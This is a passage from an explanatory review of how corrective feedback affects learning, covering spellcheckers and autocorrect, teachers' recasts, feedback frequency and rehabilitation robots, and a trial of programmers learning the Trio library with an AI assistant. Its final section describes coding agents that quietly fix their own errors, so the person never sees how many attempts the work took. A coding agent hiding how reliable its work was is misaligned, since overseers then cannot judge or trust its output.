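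The teaching spellchecker may also have benefited from having more users who spoke English as their first language (26 of 27, compared with 21 of the 28 Word users), since some of the rules address mistakes that English speakers are prone to make, such as writing *asociación* with a double *s*. Extra practice does not explain the result, because the groups spent similar amounts of time on the exercises.

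The second test came only three days after the last practice session. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore gave a third a week later, but only 56 of the original 107 students took all three. In the group without a spellchecker, the students who had dropped out by then had averaged 13.0 mistakes on the first test, compared with 8.1 for those who stayed. Comparing only the remaining students would have been misleading, so the researchers left the third test out. They also did not record what students noticed as they typed, so their explanation that autocorrect hid the mistakes is plausible but not based on observation.

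### What flagging teaches

Other research gives firmer evidence that flagging can teach spelling. Lin, Liu and Paas (2017), in *Effects of spell checkers on English as a second language students*, had 88 Taiwanese university students proofread an English text containing 23 common misspellings. The students worked with no help, with red underlines alone, with underlines and a computerised dictionary, or with underlines and a menu of spellings to choose from. They then looked for mistakes in similar passages.

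All three groups that had seen underlines became better than the unaided group at spotting misspellings, and they were still better a day later. By then, only the students who had used the dictionary or the menu were also better at correcting them. As with Pashler's word learners, marking an answer wrong without showing the right one did little to help people remember the right answer. But underlines alone did teach students to spot mistakes, which an experiment that scored only correct answers would have missed. Spotting mistakes may be the more useful skill for someone who has to check another person's or a machine's work.

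Lin and colleagues concluded that people learned more when they put effort into finding the right spelling. Their experiment did not include autocorrect, so it cannot show how much students would have learned from silent correction. The students were also proofreading someone else's text, and they may react differently to their own mistakes.

Research on teachers' written corrections offers little support for making learners find the answer themselves. EunYoung Kang and Zhaohong Han's 2015 meta-analysis, as described by Blázquez-Carretero and Woore, found an average effect on grammatical accuracy of 0.60 when teachers supplied the right form and 0.36 when they only marked the mistake. The difference was not statistically significant, but it favours showing students the right form. A student who only sees a mark may replace one mistake with another or get stuck.

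### A direct comparison with autocorrect

In *Tools That Teach Too*, a doctoral dissertation with five experiments, Fleming (2019) compared autocorrect with a spellchecker that underlines mistakes and offers a menu. In the first experiment, 18 students copied three short passages containing 27 misspelled words and tried to correct them. They did this first without help, then with either Word's autocorrect or its spellchecker menu, and then without help again. On the last attempt, students who had used the menu left about 37 percent fewer mistakes than those who had used autocorrect, after adjusting for their scores on the first attempt.

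This is weaker evidence against silent correction than it seems, because the tools had not worked equally well. Everyone who used autocorrect still had at least two misspellings in the finished text, while most people who used the menu had none, so autocorrect users had seen fewer correct spellings. When the same words appeared in a new passage, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

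For the second experiment, Fleming built an autocorrect system that made far fewer mistakes. Each time a person pressed the space bar, the program compared the last word with a small dictionary and replaced it with the closest match. The menu also became easier to use, because someone who copied a misspelling such as "freind" from the passage always saw the right spelling first. People had to spell at least 25 of the 27 words correctly with help before they could continue. Now that both groups saw nearly all the right spellings, the final test showed no significant difference between the tools among the 22 participants. Nor did two further experiments, one with harder words and one in which the menu offered only one spelling.

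These results cannot prove that the tools teach equally well, especially when an experiment has only 22 participants. But they raise the possibility that people learn from seeing the right spelling, whether or not they chose it from a menu. Fleming's final experiment tested this by having one group copy passages that were already correct. People who used ordinary autocorrect or the ordinary menu did not learn detectably more than people in that group.

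That experiment also included three new tools:

| Tool | What happened to a misspelled word |
|---|---|
| Highlighted autocorrect | The program replaced the word and highlighted the new version. |
| Retyping | The program deleted the word, displayed the right spelling and had the person type it in full. |
| Repairing | The misspelled word stayed on the page next to the right spelling, and the person edited it letter by letter. |

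Only the repairing tool taught people more than copying correct text did. It was also the only new tool that showed the wrong and right spellings together while the person worked out the difference, which is in line with Swain's idea of noticing the gap. With highlighting, people could see that the program had changed a word, but the original spelling was already gone. Showing people what the software changed may therefore be more useful than alerting them that it corrected something.

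Fleming's experiments weaken the case against autocorrect less than they first appear to. Participants knew the passages contained misspellings and were trying to fix them, so they had a reason to pay attention to spelling. Fleming also supplied the mistakes, whereas the Spanish students made their own and may have believed they were right. Finally, Fleming tested people on the words they had practised, while the Spanish trial tested the same rules with new words. Someone can learn the spelling of *automático* from autocorrect without learning the rule that also applies to *matemáticas*.

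In the experiments by Lira and colleagues, the people who learned from AI-revised cover letters had similarly been prepared by a lesson in good writing. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email may have had no such lesson and may be thinking about something else.

### Recasts in French lessons

A recast, like autocorrect, gives the learner the right form with no clear sign that anything was wrong. In one Canadian classroom, a child asked about "l'eau érable", leaving out the "d'" in the French for maple water. The teacher answered "L'eau d'érable" and added "C'est bien" ("That's good"). The child could easily have taken this as agreement.

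The example comes from *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (Lyster and Ranta, 1997), which analysed 18.3 hours of lessons in four primary immersion classes near Montreal, where children learn subjects such as science and mathematics in French. About a third of the children's turns contained a mistake, a word of English or an earlier problem that still needed fixing, and the teachers responded to 62 percent of these. Of the teachers' 686 responses, 375 were recasts.

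Lyster and Ranta then looked at how the children responded to the corrections. They counted any reaction as "uptake", even if the child only said yes or made another mistake, and separately recorded how often a child produced the right form.

| Teacher's response | Example | Times used | Any reaction | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | "L'eau d'érable." | 375 | 31% | 18% |
| Elicitation | "Le chien peut…" ("The dog can…"), with a pause for the child to finish | 94 | 100% | 46% |
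| Request to clarify | "Pardon?" | 73 | 88% | 27% |
| Comment or question about the language | "Do we say *le éléphant*?" | 58 | 86% | 45% |
| Explicit correction | "Not *grosseurs*. *Longueurs*." | 50 | 50% | 36% |
| Repetition of the mistake | "*Le girafe*?" | 36 | 78% | 31% |

Recasts were the teachers' favourite method and the least likely to get a reaction. Lyster and Ranta thought that the children often failed to recognise them as corrections. Recasts sound like repetition, and French-speaking teachers even call them *échos*. Teachers also repeated correct sentences to show approval or keep the conversation going, so a child had to work out whether a repetition was a correction.

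However, a child who does not react may still have learned something. A recast already gives the answer, whereas a teacher who says "Le chien peut…" and waits is asking the child for it. When a correction got no reaction, three quarters of the time it was because the teacher had moved on. The child may have heard the right form and noticed how it differed from their own, but had no chance to respond.

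A child can also repeat a teacher's words without understanding them, just as the student RM typed the commands that the LISP tutor asked for. Even a child who repairs a sentence unaided may already have known the right form. Lyster and Ranta described an exchange from earlier research in which a student called the end of a letter "the thing at the bottom" and, when the teacher repeated this with surprise, immediately supplied the proper term. The reply shows that the student knew the term, but not that they learned it from the correction.

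Lyster and Ranta recorded reactions in class and did not test the children afterwards. They wrote that any claims about learning "remain speculative" and left the question to experiments.

### What students learn from recasts

Lyster and Saito (2010) combined 15 of these classroom studies, with 827 learners in total, in *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA* (second language acquisition). They grouped elicitations, requests to clarify, comments and the teacher's repetition of a mistake together as prompts, because none of them gives the right answer. The table shows the average effects, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

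| Feedback | Compared with students who got no planned feedback | Compared with the same students before the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Recasts | 0.53 (0.32 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.86) |
| Prompts | 0.83 (0.56 to 1.10) | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.39) |
| Explicit correction | 0.84 (0.57 to 1.11) | 0.60 (0.23 to 0.97) |

Recasts had a medium effect on students' learning, even though most recasts in the Montreal classrooms got no reaction. Prompts appeared to have a larger effect. The intervals for recasts and prompts overlap in the first column but not in the second, so Lyster and Saito found a statistically significant advantage for prompts only when they compared students with their own earlier scores. This comparison is weaker because students also improve through ordinary lessons and by taking the same kind of test twice. Students without planned feedback improved by 0.39 on the same measure.

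The benefits of feedback also lasted. Across all types of feedback, the average effect was 0.63 on tests within a week and 0.84 on tests two to six weeks later, although not every study included a later test. The Spanish spelling trial could not show whether benefits lasted.

Prompts might work better than recasts because they make it clearer that something is wrong, or because they make students search for the answer. The results for explicit correction help separate these explanations, since it also makes the mistake clear but gives the answer away. In several of the studies, the teacher led students into making a mistake, wrote it on the board, crossed it out, wrote the right form and explained it. If searching were essential, this should have worked less well than prompting. In the comparison with other students, it worked about as well (0.84 against 0.83), which suggests that recasts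 may work less well because students don't notice that they made a mistake. The second column does not show the same pattern, but its figure for explicit correction comes from only three studies.

Pointing out errors does not always help. In one of the 15 studies, Robert DeKeyser followed two high-school French classes in Belgium for a year. One teacher corrected spoken mistakes as often and as explicitly as possible, and the other avoided correcting them. According to Lyster and Ranta, the classes did not differ overall in how well they learned French. On speaking tasks, students with little external motivation did better with correction, and those with a lot did better without it.

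### The dispute over prompts and recasts

*The case against the case against recasts* (Goo and Mackey, 2013) argued that the evidence for preferring prompts was unsound. More than 60 studies had examined feedback and conversation in language learning, and many had linked recasts to progress. *The Case for Variety in Corrective Feedback Research* (Lyster and Ranta, 2013) replied in the same journal issue.

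One objection is that any advantage prompts have over recasts could come from extra practice, not from the fact that recasts are silent. A student who gets a prompt usually tries the sentence again, while a student who hears a recast often does not. In their reply, Lyster and Ranta pointed to a laboratory study by Roy Lyster and Jesús Izquierdo in which only the prompted learners could try again, yet both groups learned equally well. This makes it less likely that extra practice always gives prompts an advantage. But prompts had no advantage in that study, so it doesn't show what would cause one.

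Goo and Mackey also objected that researchers had compared several kinds of prompt with a single kind of recast. Lyster and Ranta accepted that variety might contribute to the effect of prompts. They said that students in the studies had received different kinds of feedback but not more of it, and that recasts vary too.

A third objection was that many students already knew the grammar or were taught it during the experiment. Lyster and Ranta answered that all the groups in the main classroom studies, including those that got no feedback, had the same lessons, so the lessons could not explain the differences between them. They also regarded practice with half-known grammar as a large part of what language teaching is for. The objection does limit what the results show, though. A prompt can help students retrieve something they partly know, but unlike a recast, it cannot supply a word they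 have never met.

Goo and Mackey favoured laboratory studies, where recasts do well, because researchers cannot control conditions well enough in classrooms. In an earlier meta-analysis of conversation-based learning, which covered more than recasts, they found an average immediate effect of 0.96 in laboratories and 0.57 in classrooms. One possible reason is that a learner alone with a researcher hears more consistent corrections and has fewer distractions. Lyster and Ranta argued that teachers need evidence from classrooms, and noted that recasts seem to work best where lessons already focus on correct language. Students in such lessons have good reason to treat a repetition as a correction, but they may not notice the same recast in a science lesson.

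The classroom experiments gave mixed results, as Lyster and Ranta acknowledged. In a study of children in French immersion, recasts worked as well as prompts on speaking tests but less well on writing tests. Chinese university students learned irregular English past tenses equally well from both, but learned the regular *-ed* ending better from prompts. The noticing hypothesis would predict the result for the Chinese students, because "went" is obviously different from "goed", while the difference between "walk" and "walked" is easy to miss in speech.

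Existing knowledge also seems to matter. Ahlem Ammar and Nina Spada taught English possessives to French-speaking children of about 11. Recasts and prompts worked equally well for children who scored high on the first test, but prompts worked better for those who scored low. A recast is not very direct, so this result may not conflict with Shute's conclusion that beginners may gain more from direct correction. A child who confuses "his" and "her" may not hear that the teacher has swapped one for the other. A weak speller may likewise not notice that autocorrect has added an accent. The Spanish trial included students from near-beginners to upper intermediate, but Blázquez-Carretero and Woore did not report whether the weaker ones learned less from silent correction.

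## Physical guidance in movement training

A coach who holds a beginner's arms through a golf swing corrects the movement as it happens. Some rehabilitation robots do the same for people recovering from a stroke by pushing an arm or leg back whenever it leaves the right path. Someone whose limb never leaves the path may have no mistake to notice, whereas a student who misses a teacher's recast has at least made one. The theory behind this worry came largely from simpler experiments, in which people moved unaided and were then told how far off they had been.

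### The guidance hypothesis

Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis in a 1984 review of feedback experiments, few of which had tested people after the feedback stopped. According to the hypothesis, frequent feedback can help during practice but hurt performance later because learners come to rely on it as part of the task. Physical guidance carries the same risk, because a learner can rely on being pushed and never learn which muscles to use.

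The US Army paid for some of the early tests because it trained soldiers to shoot with good feedback but needed them to shoot in smoke and poor light. In one test, described in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988), 72 students learned to move a slide along a track in exactly one second. They saw their times after each attempt or in batches of up to 15, as in the timing experiment that Shute describes. During practice, the average bias (how far people's times were too long or too short overall) was 22 milliseconds with feedback after every attempt and 52 with feedback after every 15. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did not differ reliably. After two days, the bias was about 51 milliseconds for students who had received feedback after every attempt and 26 for those who had received it after every 15. Schmidt and Shapiro's text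 assigns these last two figures to the opposite groups, but their conclusions make sense only with the figures as given here.

The groups were about equally consistent from one attempt to the next. The students who had received constant feedback seem to have drifted from the target without realising it, perhaps because they had little practice at judging their own attempts, like the LISP students whom a tutor corrected at once. But Schmidt and Shapiro got weaker results when they tested related ideas. Asking 64 students to guess their times before hearing them made no difference on a test ten minutes later. In another experiment with 48 students, those who heard their time after every third attempt did not do reliably better two days later than those who heard it every time.

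Carolee Winstein, then a doctoral student in the same laboratory, published the best-known experiments with Schmidt in 1990. People learned to move a lever in a set pattern of positions and times. In the first experiment, feedback after every attempt did not harm later performance. In the second, one group got feedback after every attempt, and the other got it after half of them, frequently at first and less often later. The second group did better on a later test with no feedback. *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007) puts the effect size for reduced feedback in Winstein and Schmidt's work at 0.67, which is fairly large but based on only 58 people.

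### The case against the feedback effect

Marschall and colleagues combined 40 studies and could not confirm that less feedback generally hurts performance during practice but helps learning. The pattern appeared only with artificial laboratory tasks, with a lot of practice, and when people were adjusting a familiar movement to a particular value, such as a duration.

Later reviews did not support the hypothesis either. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of reduced feedback on performance, whether measured during practice, soon afterwards or later. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, a conference abstract covering 37 studies, reports an average benefit of 0.21 on delayed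 tests and 0.06 on immediate ones. The difference is in the predicted direction, but chance could easily produce one that size (p = .47).

McKay and colleagues also concluded that the studies were far too small to detect the effects researchers were looking for. Journals tend to favour positive results, and small studies produce them mostly when chance exaggerates an effect, so the published record may make reduced feedback look better than it is. Negative results can end up in doctoral theses such as Kirazci's *Cognitive Learning Strategies to Mimic Knowledge of Results Manipulations* (1998), in which four experiments found no benefit from reduced feedback before a fifth found one.

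Sometimes more feedback is better. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) found that people who received full feedback on a ski simulator outperformed a control group, while those who received half as much fell in between. Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016) taught people an unfamiliar way of coordinating their joints, using sound as feedback during the movement. Those who heard it on every attempt made smaller errors than those who heard it on half, both immediately afterwards and the next day, when there was no sound.

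These results weaken the claim that frequent feedback makes people dependent on it. They are less relevant to robots that keep a limb on course, because that guidance removes an error signal, whereas telling people how long a movement took gives them an extra one.

In a 1995 experiment described by Marschall and colleagues, Goodwin and Meeuwsen told some golfers the result of every putt and others only the results of putts that missed the target distance by more than 10 percent. The first group putted best in practice, but the second did best on later tests. Golfers in the second group knew that hearing nothing meant they had putted well. A patient guided by a robot can't tell from a smooth movement whether they moved well themselves.

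### How a robot cancels an error

Marchal–Crespo, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Learning a locomotor task*, used a stepping machine called MARCOS, which moves a person's knees up and down with compressed air while the person lies in a brain scanner. Its guidance works like this:

1. Sensors measure the position of the knee, and the controller subtracts it from the position the knee should have.
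2. The controller pushes the knee towards the right position, harder when the gap is larger.
3. It stores the gap at each point of the step, along with the correction it made there.
4. On the next step it adds a push based on that record, slightly early because air takes time to travel through the tubes.

The last two steps let the controller cancel a repeated error before the leg has moved far off course, instead of only reacting after the error has begun. An autopilot can similarly keep a pilot from noticing a fault by compensating for it.

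The nervous system also uses errors to adjust movements. If a person reaches too far to the left, they can aim further right next time. When a robot pushes the arm back on course, the person sees and feels a reach that went well and has little to correct. They might work out what went wrong from feeling the push, but a push that comes early and smoothly on every step may feel like part of the movement.

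### Why patients may stop trying

Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, calls another problem "slacking", in which effort slowly and automatically decreases when the error is small. The term does not imply laziness. Moving takes energy, and a nervous system that saves energy whenever the movement is going well will keep trying to do less.

*Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes models in which people adapt by weighing error against effort. In simplified form:

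next effort = f × present effort + g × present error

Here f is a little below 1, so effort fades unless an error renews it, and g is how strongly the person reacts to an error. If f is 0.9 and a robot removes all error, effort falls to about 35 percent of its starting level after ten movements.

MARCOS updates its stored push by the same kind of rule, so the person and the robot are in effect two learners sharing one error. An example with invented numbers shows what happens once both have settled. A movement needs 100 units of force, and any shortfall is the error. The person has an f of 0.9 and a g of 0.5, and the robot also has a g of 0.5.

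| Robot's help | Force from the person | Force from the robot | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 0 | 17 |
| Fades quickly (f = 0.5) | 71 | 14 | 14 |
| Fades slowly (f = 0.98) | 16 | 81 | 3 |

A robot that nearly eliminates a patient's movement errors also ends up doing most of the work of moving the limb, so someone watching the movement would think that patient was doing best.

Limited clinical evidence supports the same conclusion. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more recovered less, though severe injuries might cause both the slacking and the poorer recovery. Reinkensmeyer, who has built therapy robots for about 35 years, knows of only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the treatment it was compared with. One used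 an early version of the Lokomat, a robot for walking therapy, that had no measures against slacking. In the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while the patients stayed passive.

Engineers have responded with "assist-as-needed" control. The patient starts the movement, and the robot helps only when performance falls below an acceptable level, then adjusts its help to keep the patient succeeding at a target rate. In the table, this corresponds to help that fades quickly. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* describes a test in which two patients used a robot of this type for five trials. The robot's assistance did not increase over the trials, as it would have if the patients had slacked. The test was too small to show whether such control improves recovery.

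Patients who can hardly move need physical help to practise a movement, and some movements, such as walking after a spinal injury, are dangerous to attempt unaided. Reinkensmeyer also argues that help lets patients succeed, which keeps them motivated through the very large amounts of practice that recovery requires.

### Making errors bigger

With error amplification, the controller in step 2 above pushes the knee away from the right position instead of towards it, and pushes harder as the gap grows. An error too small to notice becomes large enough for the person to feel and correct.

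Marchal-Crespo and colleagues compared four types of practice in 22 healthy young adults. A machine moved each person's dominant leg, and the person had to match it with the other leg in an alternating step. Everyone first practised with guidance, staying passive while the machine moved both legs. They then practised in three other ways, in random order: without guidance, with amplified errors, and with brief random pushes. Each type of practice consisted of 30 nine-second trials, followed by a 100-second test without help or disturbance. The table compares the other three tests with the one that followed guidance.

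| Practice | Everyone | Less skilled half | More skilled half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | No reliable change | Improved (p = .028) | No reliable change |
| Amplified errors | No reliable change | Improved (p = .020) | No reliable change |
| Random pushes | Improved (p = .022) | Unclear (p = .099) | No reliable change |

Marchal-Crespo and colleagues concluded that amplifying errors suits less skilled people, perhaps because it makes the errors easier to detect, and that random pushes help by keeping people attentive. Muscle activity was lowest under guidance and highest with amplified errors, which fits part of this explanation.

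However, the experiment can't show that guidance teaches less. Guidance always came first, so people had practised more by the time they took the later tests. Among the less skilled half, amplification did not beat practice without guidance (p = .41). The researchers also formed the two halves by sorting people by their errors on the test after guidance, then measured improvement from that same test. Some people in the worse half had probably just had a bad run, and would have improved next time whatever they did in between.

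An earlier study by Marie-Hélène Milot and colleagues (2010) compared guidance with error amplification in a pinball-like game that depends on timing. More skilled players learned more from amplified errors, and less skilled players learned more from guidance. According to Marchal–Crespo and colleagues, a study of reaching after stroke similarly found that amplification worked better for mildly impaired patients and guidance for severely impaired ones. *Bayesian Estimation of Potential Performance Improvement Elicited by Robot-Guided Training* also found that guidance improved the performance of people who started with little skill and barely changed that of skilled people. Sorting people by their starting scores could again have exaggerated the contrast.

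Beginners gained from amplified errors in the stepping task but from guidance in pinball, perhaps because the tasks differ in difficulty. Stepping in time with a machine is simple enough that a beginner who notices an error can usually fix it. A beginner at a harder game already makes plenty of errors and may not know how to fix them, so making them larger adds no useful information. Skilled steppers made such small errors that there was little to amplify.

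*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, from 2009, reported that error amplification had improved reaching and walking after stroke in the short term where ordinary practice had not, but that its long-term benefits were unknown. Amplification can also be discouraging. In *Haptic Error Modulation Outperforms Visual Error Amplification*, people who saw their errors enlarged on a screen felt less competent during training than the control group did, though the difference disappeared once the display returned to normal. Such feelings are a poor guide to learning. Schmidt and Bjork cite a study of keyboard training in which people learned least from the practice schedules they liked most.

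### When it helps to prevent mistakes

People benefit from their errors only if they can remember them as errors. *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, a study of tracing curves, notes the old fear that errors made in practice will persist, but a correction seems to prevent this for most people.

People with amnesia may not remember being corrected. In 1994 Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson compared two ways of teaching them words. In one, people guessed each word from its first letters before hearing the answer. In the other, called errorless learning, they heard the answer straight away, so they had no chance to guess wrong. The people with amnesia remembered more words after errorless learning. Baddeley and Wilson argued that making any response, right or wrong, strengthens the habit of making it again. People without amnesia can remember that a guess was wrong and reject it, but people with amnesia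 have to rely on the habit.

People with ordinary memories remember less later when they succeed too easily early in practice. In an experiment by Landauer and Bjork that Schmidt and Bjork describe, people saw a name once and then tried to recall it three times. When the tests came one right after another, people got about 95 percent right during practice but only 33 percent half an hour later. With four or five other items before each test, they got 43 percent right during practice and 41 percent later. They remembered most, 48 percent, when the gaps began at zero or one item and grew to nine or ten. The first test was then so easy that they could hardly fail, and each later one was harder, much as an assist-as-needed robot withdraws its help as a patient gets stronger.

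## A coding assistant and programmers learning a new library

Programmers who work alone still get plenty of error signals, because code that breaks a rule crashes or prints a warning, usually with the line number. An AI assistant that writes working code prevents many of these messages. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers then learn less. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants. The assistant in the trial used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

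### The Trio trial

The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week and had all tried AI coding tools. Anthropic described them as mostly junior in its summary of the trial, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as downloading one file while waiting for another. About three quarters had used asyncio, a better-known library for similar work. Like the professional in Fan's example, they were experienced programmers but new to this library.

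After a short warm-up without AI, they had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone got starter code, a short explanation of the relevant Trio concepts and access to web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible.

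Participants then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points. They had to find faults in code, work out what code did and answer questions about concepts. They did not have to write code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want small syntax mistakes to affect the scores.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In a pilot with 39 people, 35 percent of those assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, with 107 people and a stricter warning, about 25 percent of that group still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

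In the main trial, the AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz and the control group about 65 percent (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The paper reports the gap as 17 percent, but it also reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percent. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from small (a d of about 0.2) to very large (about 1.3). The control group did better at every level of coding experience.

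The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the control group about 25, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.391). Some people saved little time because they spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant. But four people in the control group reached the 35-minute limit before finishing the second task, while everyone with the assistant finished it. Those four would have needed longer, so the assistant may have saved more time than the averages suggest.

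### The errors that people met

The median participant in the control group encountered three errors while running code, compared with one in the AI group. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had the assistant. On the quiz, the gap between the groups was largest for questions about finding faults and smallest for questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the control group became better at debugging by fixing more errors themselves. However, they had not planned to compare types of question, so this result needs confirming in another trial.

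Many of the errors were slips, such as a mistyped variable name, and had nothing to teach about Trio. Others came from misunderstanding the library, and the control group met many more of these. For example, Trio runs background jobs in a "nursery", a block of code that waits until all its jobs have finished. Someone new to Trio might start a job like this:

`nursery.start_soon(say_hello())`

The brackets after `say_hello` call the function immediately and pass its result to Trio. Trio needs the function itself so that it can make the call, and the program stops with a TypeError. The correct version is `nursery.start_soon(say_hello)`. A programmer who works out why the brackets matter has learned how Trio starts jobs, one of the quiz's seven topics.

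A programmer whose assistant writes the line correctly never sees that message, which makes this a case of substitution.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they used the assistant.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
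| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with questions and ended by handing over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

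The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the control group. The other twelve averaged about 33 percent, so they account for the AI group's lower score.

Some of these results fit the idea that people learn from errors. The seven who asked only about concepts met many errors, fixed them without help and scored about the same as the control group. The four who kept asking the assistant to debug also had problems to learn from, but they let the assistant solve them and scored lowest. They resemble RM, the LISP student who typed the commands the tutor called for without understanding them. People may learn little from an error message unless they work out what caused it.

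The two highest scorers don't fit this pattern so well. They had the assistant write the code, so they had less need to work through errors themselves, and then they asked questions about the code. The explanations may have taught them what other people learned from mistakes. But with only two people, the high score could be luck.

The nine people who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as the nine who pasted it in. Retyping had not helped Fleming's spellers either.

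### Other explanations for the gap

People chose how to use the assistant, so the patterns may reflect differences between the people. The four in the debugging group took the longest, at 31 minutes. They may have found Trio difficult from the start, which would explain why they kept asking for help and did badly on the quiz.

The description of that group is also poorly supported. Its four members made between 5 and 15 requests each, so at least 20 in total, but Shen and Tamkin classified only nine requests in the whole AI group as debugging. More than half of the four members' requests must therefore have been something else. Across the AI group, people with a higher share of debugging requests tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.41, p = 0.043), but this result also depends on only nine debugging requests.

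Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the AI and control groups at random, so self-selection doesn't bias the comparison between them. But the assistant changed several things at once. People who had it encountered fewer errors and also spent less time writing code. One said that the assistant had made them lazy and that they had read the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have. A trial could isolate the effect of errors by giving everyone the same working code and letting only some people see an earlier version fail.

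Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much they would have remembered a week later. They also had little reason to learn Trio well, since they received a flat fee of $150 and did not need the library for their jobs.

People in the control group rated their own learning higher than people in the AI group did, and several AI users wrote that they wished they had paid more attention. This suggests that people can sometimes tell when help has made them learn less. However, participants answered the survey after the quiz, so they may have realized how little they knew only by taking it.

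### Other trials with programmers

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) also found lower quiz scores among programmers who had used AI. It analysed results from 55 novices who had 30 minutes for three tasks in C. Some used ChatGPT, and the others could use only Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT users wrote better code, scoring 89 percent against 69 percent. But they scored 41 percent against 53 percent on a quiz straight afterwards, and 39 percent against 52 percent on the same questions two days later. The gap after two days was fairly large (an effect size of 0.77), but it was already there on the first quiz, and the ChatGPT users did not forget measurably faster.

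This quiz measured something different from the one on Trio. Some questions covered general programming, and others covered details of the code the student had submitted. Right after the tasks, 85 percent of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 percent of the ChatGPT users. But a student who forgets a line that a chatbot wrote may still be able to write one. The ChatGPT users had also spent 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the others, so they had less practice.

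Other studies found no clear harm. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier study in which AI help did not significantly change what Python beginners remembered, either immediately or a week later. *Knowledge Markers* (2026), a paper on the design of programming courses, describes an experiment by Bassner and colleagues in which students worked without AI, with a general chatbot, or with an AI tutor that gave advice but no solutions. Both kinds of AI improved students' scores on the exercise and reduced their frustration, but neither improved their learning.

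*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants. In exams taken without AI, students who had learned with it did about as well as those who had not (average effect −0.06, 95 percent confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). When they could use AI in the exam, they did much better (0.76).

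The Trio result is well outside that first interval. Maier and colleagues stopped searching in December 2025, so they did not include it, but one small trial would not have changed the average much. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so an average near zero could hide harm in some courses and benefits in others. Six of the ten studies also lacked a full experimental design, so the students who used AI may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

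A trial outside programming suggests that people's goals matter. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The students with AI access had ChatGPT with GPT-4o, the model used in the Trio trial. Fan cited this trial as showing a benefit. A week later, there was still a gain of 0.21 standard deviations on tests without AI.

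Those students knew that their pay depended on how well they did, and Contractor and Reyes told them to study as they normally would for a college assignment. The programmers learning Trio were paid a flat fee and told to hurry. Among the students who used AI, 61 percent used it mainly to support their own work and only 9 percent mainly to do the work for them. Half of the programmers whom Shen and Tamkin classified fell into the three low-scoring patterns. The subjects and tests differed too, but the two studies show that use of the same model can accompany either a gain or a loss.

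### Agents that repair their own code

In the Trio trial, people had to put the assistant's code into their file, run it and read any error message themselves. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can do all of this. A typical agent works like this:

1. Read the person's request and the relevant files.
2. Edit the files.
3. Run the program or its tests.
4. If something fails, use the error message to change the code, then run it again.
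5. When the tests pass, present the finished change with a summary.

Suppose the agent writes `nursery.start_soon(say_hello())`. Python produces the same TypeError, but the agent removes the extra brackets before the person looks. The message may remain in the agent's log, but nothing in the finished code would prompt the person to look for it. To the person, this is much like a silent correction, except that the agent made the mistake.

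The person therefore misses a lesson about Trio and some evidence of how reliable the agent is. Code that worked the first time may look the same as code that took six attempts. The faults that reach the person are those the agent could not fix or the tests did not catch. These are likely to be difficult, and a person who has never dealt with the easy ones may be poorly prepared for them.

A more capable model might have made little difference to the Trio trial, since GPT-4o could already write correct code for both tasks. Newer tools matter more because they leave people with fewer steps to do. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, partly because people in the trial had to think about the task to write a request. The trial did not test the learning modes in newer products, such as those in ChatGPT and Claude Code, which aim to build understanding.

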